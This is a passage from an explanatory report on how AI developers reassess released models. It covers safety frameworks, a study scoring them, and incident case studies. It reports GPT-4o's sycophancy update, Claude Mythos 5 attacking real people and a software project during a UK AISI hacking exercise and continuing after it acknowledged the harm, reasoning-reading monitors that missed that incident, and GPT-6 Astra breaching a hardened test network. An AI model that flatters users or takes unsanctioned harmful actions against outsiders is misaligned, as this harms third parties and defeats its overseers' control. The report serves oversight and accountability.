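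The retailer should put its auditors under the finance director, outside the product team, and give them direct access to the logs and a budget that the product team cannot cut during a bad quarter. The monthly audit of 10,000 tasks takes 500 hours and costs $10,000 at $20 an hour. A charge of one cent on each of the agent's million tasks would cover this, and the total raised would increase automatically with traffic. The retailer should also hold about $40,000 in reserve for a larger review of 40,000 payouts, since an alarm may come when money is short.

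The head of audit should be able to order a reassessment and apply the response table without asking permission. Product managers can appeal to the chief executive, but the restriction should stay in force during the appeal, or they will appeal every time. An executive who overrules the auditors should have to send the board written reasons.

The auditors should keep a list of their recommendations, the managers' replies and what happened next. If managers reject nearly all the recommendations, either the auditors are raising trivial problems or the managers are not listening. The board can find out which by reading the reasons the managers gave.

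## How AI developers have reassessed models already in use

The retailer's board can read what its auditors recommended and why the managers refused, but the public has no such record for OpenAI or Anthropic. It has to judge from developers' published policies and the few cases in which a developer explained what it had changed and why.

### What four developers promise

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. They revise these often, so the table gives the date of each version. A system card, mentioned in the last column, is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks at launch.

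| Framework | What reopens the assessment of a released model | How often | Who decides | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A regular report on all deployed models | Every three to six months | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Risk Reports, with some redactions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A significant change in how it deploys the model, or an update with unexpectedly large gains in ability | No fixed interval | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group. A board committee can overrule them | Test results at release, usually in a system card |
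| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Tests suggesting that a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, or a revised view of the threats | Regularly, with no figure | Internal governance bodies | Model cards and safety reports for major releases |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Progress in tools and methods that improve finished models | At least every six months | Executive officers or their delegates | The model's risk classification and test results |

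Anthropic reassesses its deployed models mainly on a schedule. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), a new report appears every three to six months, and the August report was 186 pages long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets rules for outside reviewers of these reports, including how the company selects them and what access they get. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on observations that could change the assessment, similar to the conditions that developers must list under the EU Code.

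The reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research centre GovAI. GovAI also fears that other developers will use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's triggers for reassessment would probably cover a powerful new tool or an unexpectedly capable update, but its framework does not require reassessment because a model's users have changed or a year has passed. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions commit the company only to regular tests, so outsiders can no longer tell whether one is late. Microsoft repeats its tests every six months, which in effect limits how long it relies on each estimate of headroom.

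All four companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so Measure 7.6 applies to their most capable models regardless of what their own policies leave out.

### How researchers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria for good practice, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They gave each company a percentage for each criterion and published a quotation and their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a specific score.

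Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The remaining 46 points were for commitments that no company had made in full.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the most worrying result for models already in use. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Without a process for finding new risks, a developer can't update its risk models to include dangers that people didn't think of before launch. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to show that a released model has exceeded the limit.

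Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Unless developers log their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are revising a commitment sensibly or backing away from it.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scorers checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose marks. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since it was scored. The study is still good evidence that outsiders could hold these companies to very few commitments at the end of 2025.

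### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model as a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. OpenAI's framework at the time consisted of these four categories and did not include flattery.

OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4o's personality in ChatGPT. An update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

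OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. People tend to like flattering answers, so the preference that helped cause the problem also made the trial look like a success. Anyone who monitors an AI system could make the same mistake. A company that monitored only customer satisfaction, for example, would have recorded the update as an improvement.

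Users noticed the problem within a day or two and posted examples online. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff following the release had agreed that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the first release.

OpenAI revised its launch process but did not change the risk rating. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the scores look good, to add tests for flattery, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. The last promise is a useful correction to any rule for screening updates, because OpenAI had expected this update to be too subtle to need an announcement.

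### Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards. Mythos 5 has some of these lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. In the summary of the original system card, Anthropic mistakenly described the model's alignment risk (the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed section.

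Other assessments soon depended on that one. In its July card for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk because Fable 5's risk was very low and Opus 5 showed nothing newly worrying. If the Fable 5 rating was wrong, the Opus 5 rating was less well supported.

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models it was testing had attacked people outside the test. It had run a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

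The institute had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that block hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to treat the exercise as having no permitted solution. These unusual conditions are a good reason not to apply the 9-in-43 rate to ordinary customers, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result for Mythos 5 itself, because Anthropic's trusted partners also use that model without the cyber safeguards.

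The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI, which checks others' risk assessments, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

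Within 17 days, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low in its August Risk Report. It repeated the new rating in the system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures". These included three incidents of its own, which it had disclosed on 30 July, so the institute's test was only part of the reason.

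Explaining the behaviour took much longer. In July Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue the task, and it regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations of the institute's incident on 23 October, almost three months after the alarm. A developer that has to explain an incident within days should probably treat its first explanation as provisional and set a date for checking it.

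The October findings show that assessors can greatly overrate a model's safety if they only ask it about right and wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked after acknowledging the harm.

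Monitoring can fail in a similar way. Anthropic tested some new monitors on its own Mythos 5 incident. Those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the incident because the reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The number of tests was probably not the trouble. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did at the institute, 20 independent runs of the same exercise would all go well only

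0.79²⁰ = about 1% of the time.

The institute's runs were not fully independent, since some agents found accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. Something similar had already happened with Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using that model more widely inside the company, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use.

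Anthropic also revised its rules for outside testers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Testers should normally cut off internet access, confirm that the task has a solution, state the limits as instructions, and monitor each run in real time. The institute adopted similar changes.

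The next model, Mythos 5.1, did not go through the same outside check. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without giving it to the institute. The pause in outside testing may partly explain this. In a simulated copy of one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This is a clear improvement, but Mythos 5.1 attacked only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how well the 30% figure predicts its behaviour in real use.

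### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the Zero Energy test

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", before releasing it. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target from a general instruction. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this rating (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model two days later (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

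The outside evidence in September was mixed. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the firm still thought the model could endanger real systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which required stronger safeguards and delayed parts of the model's development.

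In December the UK institute published new evidence on the same question. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
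| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Even with only 12 attempts, succeeding every time is strong evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker because its figure excludes unfinished runs. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and nobody was defending the network, so a real company with an alert security team might resist the attacks better.

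OpenAI's staff noticed the change in ability nearly four months before the institute published its report on 1 December. They took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and OpenAI rated that model Critical at launch. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for 89 days when the institute's report came out.

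The report therefore changed neither rating. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it checked only half of OpenAI's case for release. OpenAI had accepted the risk because it believed its safeguards would stop people from using the models' cyber abilities. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving filters and monitoring to catch the rest. Testing those layers would have given the institute better evidence of whether the release was still justified.

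Two other assessments did need revising. The institute had expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer and now needs a harder one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also told organisations to reassess their resilience. An attack that costs $168 would undermine any assumption a company had made that only a skilled team working for weeks could get into its network, even if the company had changed nothing.

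### How often developers revise system cards

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often developers revise system cards after release, or of how many Model Reports they have updated under the EU Code. The AI Office could count the updated Model Reports, since signatories must send it each new version. Revisions to system cards are harder to count, because companies use the cards unevenly, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and a developer can replace a file on its website without announcing it.

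Anthropic includes a list of changes at the front of some cards. The list for Mythos 5 includes corrections to the risk rating, some broken links and the description of a test. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a finding that had come from a different model and updated the results of an outside welfare study. These are mostly corrections to the document, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how often the company changed its assessment of a risk.

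The developer's most important revised conclusion appeared in the August Risk Report and then in the card for the next models, so someone who read only the Mythos 5 card could easily miss it. Developers could prevent this by adding a dated note to the old card whenever a later document changes its conclusions. In the note, they should state whether the change corrects an error, reflects new evidence or follows a change to the model, because only the last two are reassessments.

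### Reassessments that leave no record

These three cases are a poor sample of what developers do. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to anyone who used it, the attack at the UK institute set off a security alarm, and OpenAI had to explain its new rating before it could release the model. A slow rise in bad medical advice to a few thousand people might never become public.

Suppose a hypothetical developer reassesses its released models 40 times in a year. It finds 36 times that the original assessment still holds, adjusts a safeguard three times without announcing it, and once publishes an account of an incident. Outsiders see only the published case, in which the original judgement was wrong, so they might wrongly conclude that the developer's assessments usually fail or that it rarely checks them.

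Missed reassessments are even harder to find, because the developer may not know about them either. In one case disclosed in the August Risk Report, Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and so had to make an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk less favourable, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report, and praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. Readers who count incidents will think less of a developer that discloses more than of one that discloses nothing.

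Anthropic's search for incidents like the ones in July shows how much work it takes to find them. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that was about to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a model's reasoning had already misled one AI monitor, so Claude could have missed another incident in the same way.

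Published response times are also misleadingly short, because they are usually measured from when somebody notices the incident. The UK institute contained its incident within an hour of the alert but three days after the behaviour began. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Average response times also exclude incidents that nobody has found.

Developers could make this record much more useful without revealing secrets. Every six months, each could publish how many times it had reassessed a released model, what prompted each reassessment, how many reassessments changed a conclusion or a safeguard, and how long any problem had existed before someone found it.
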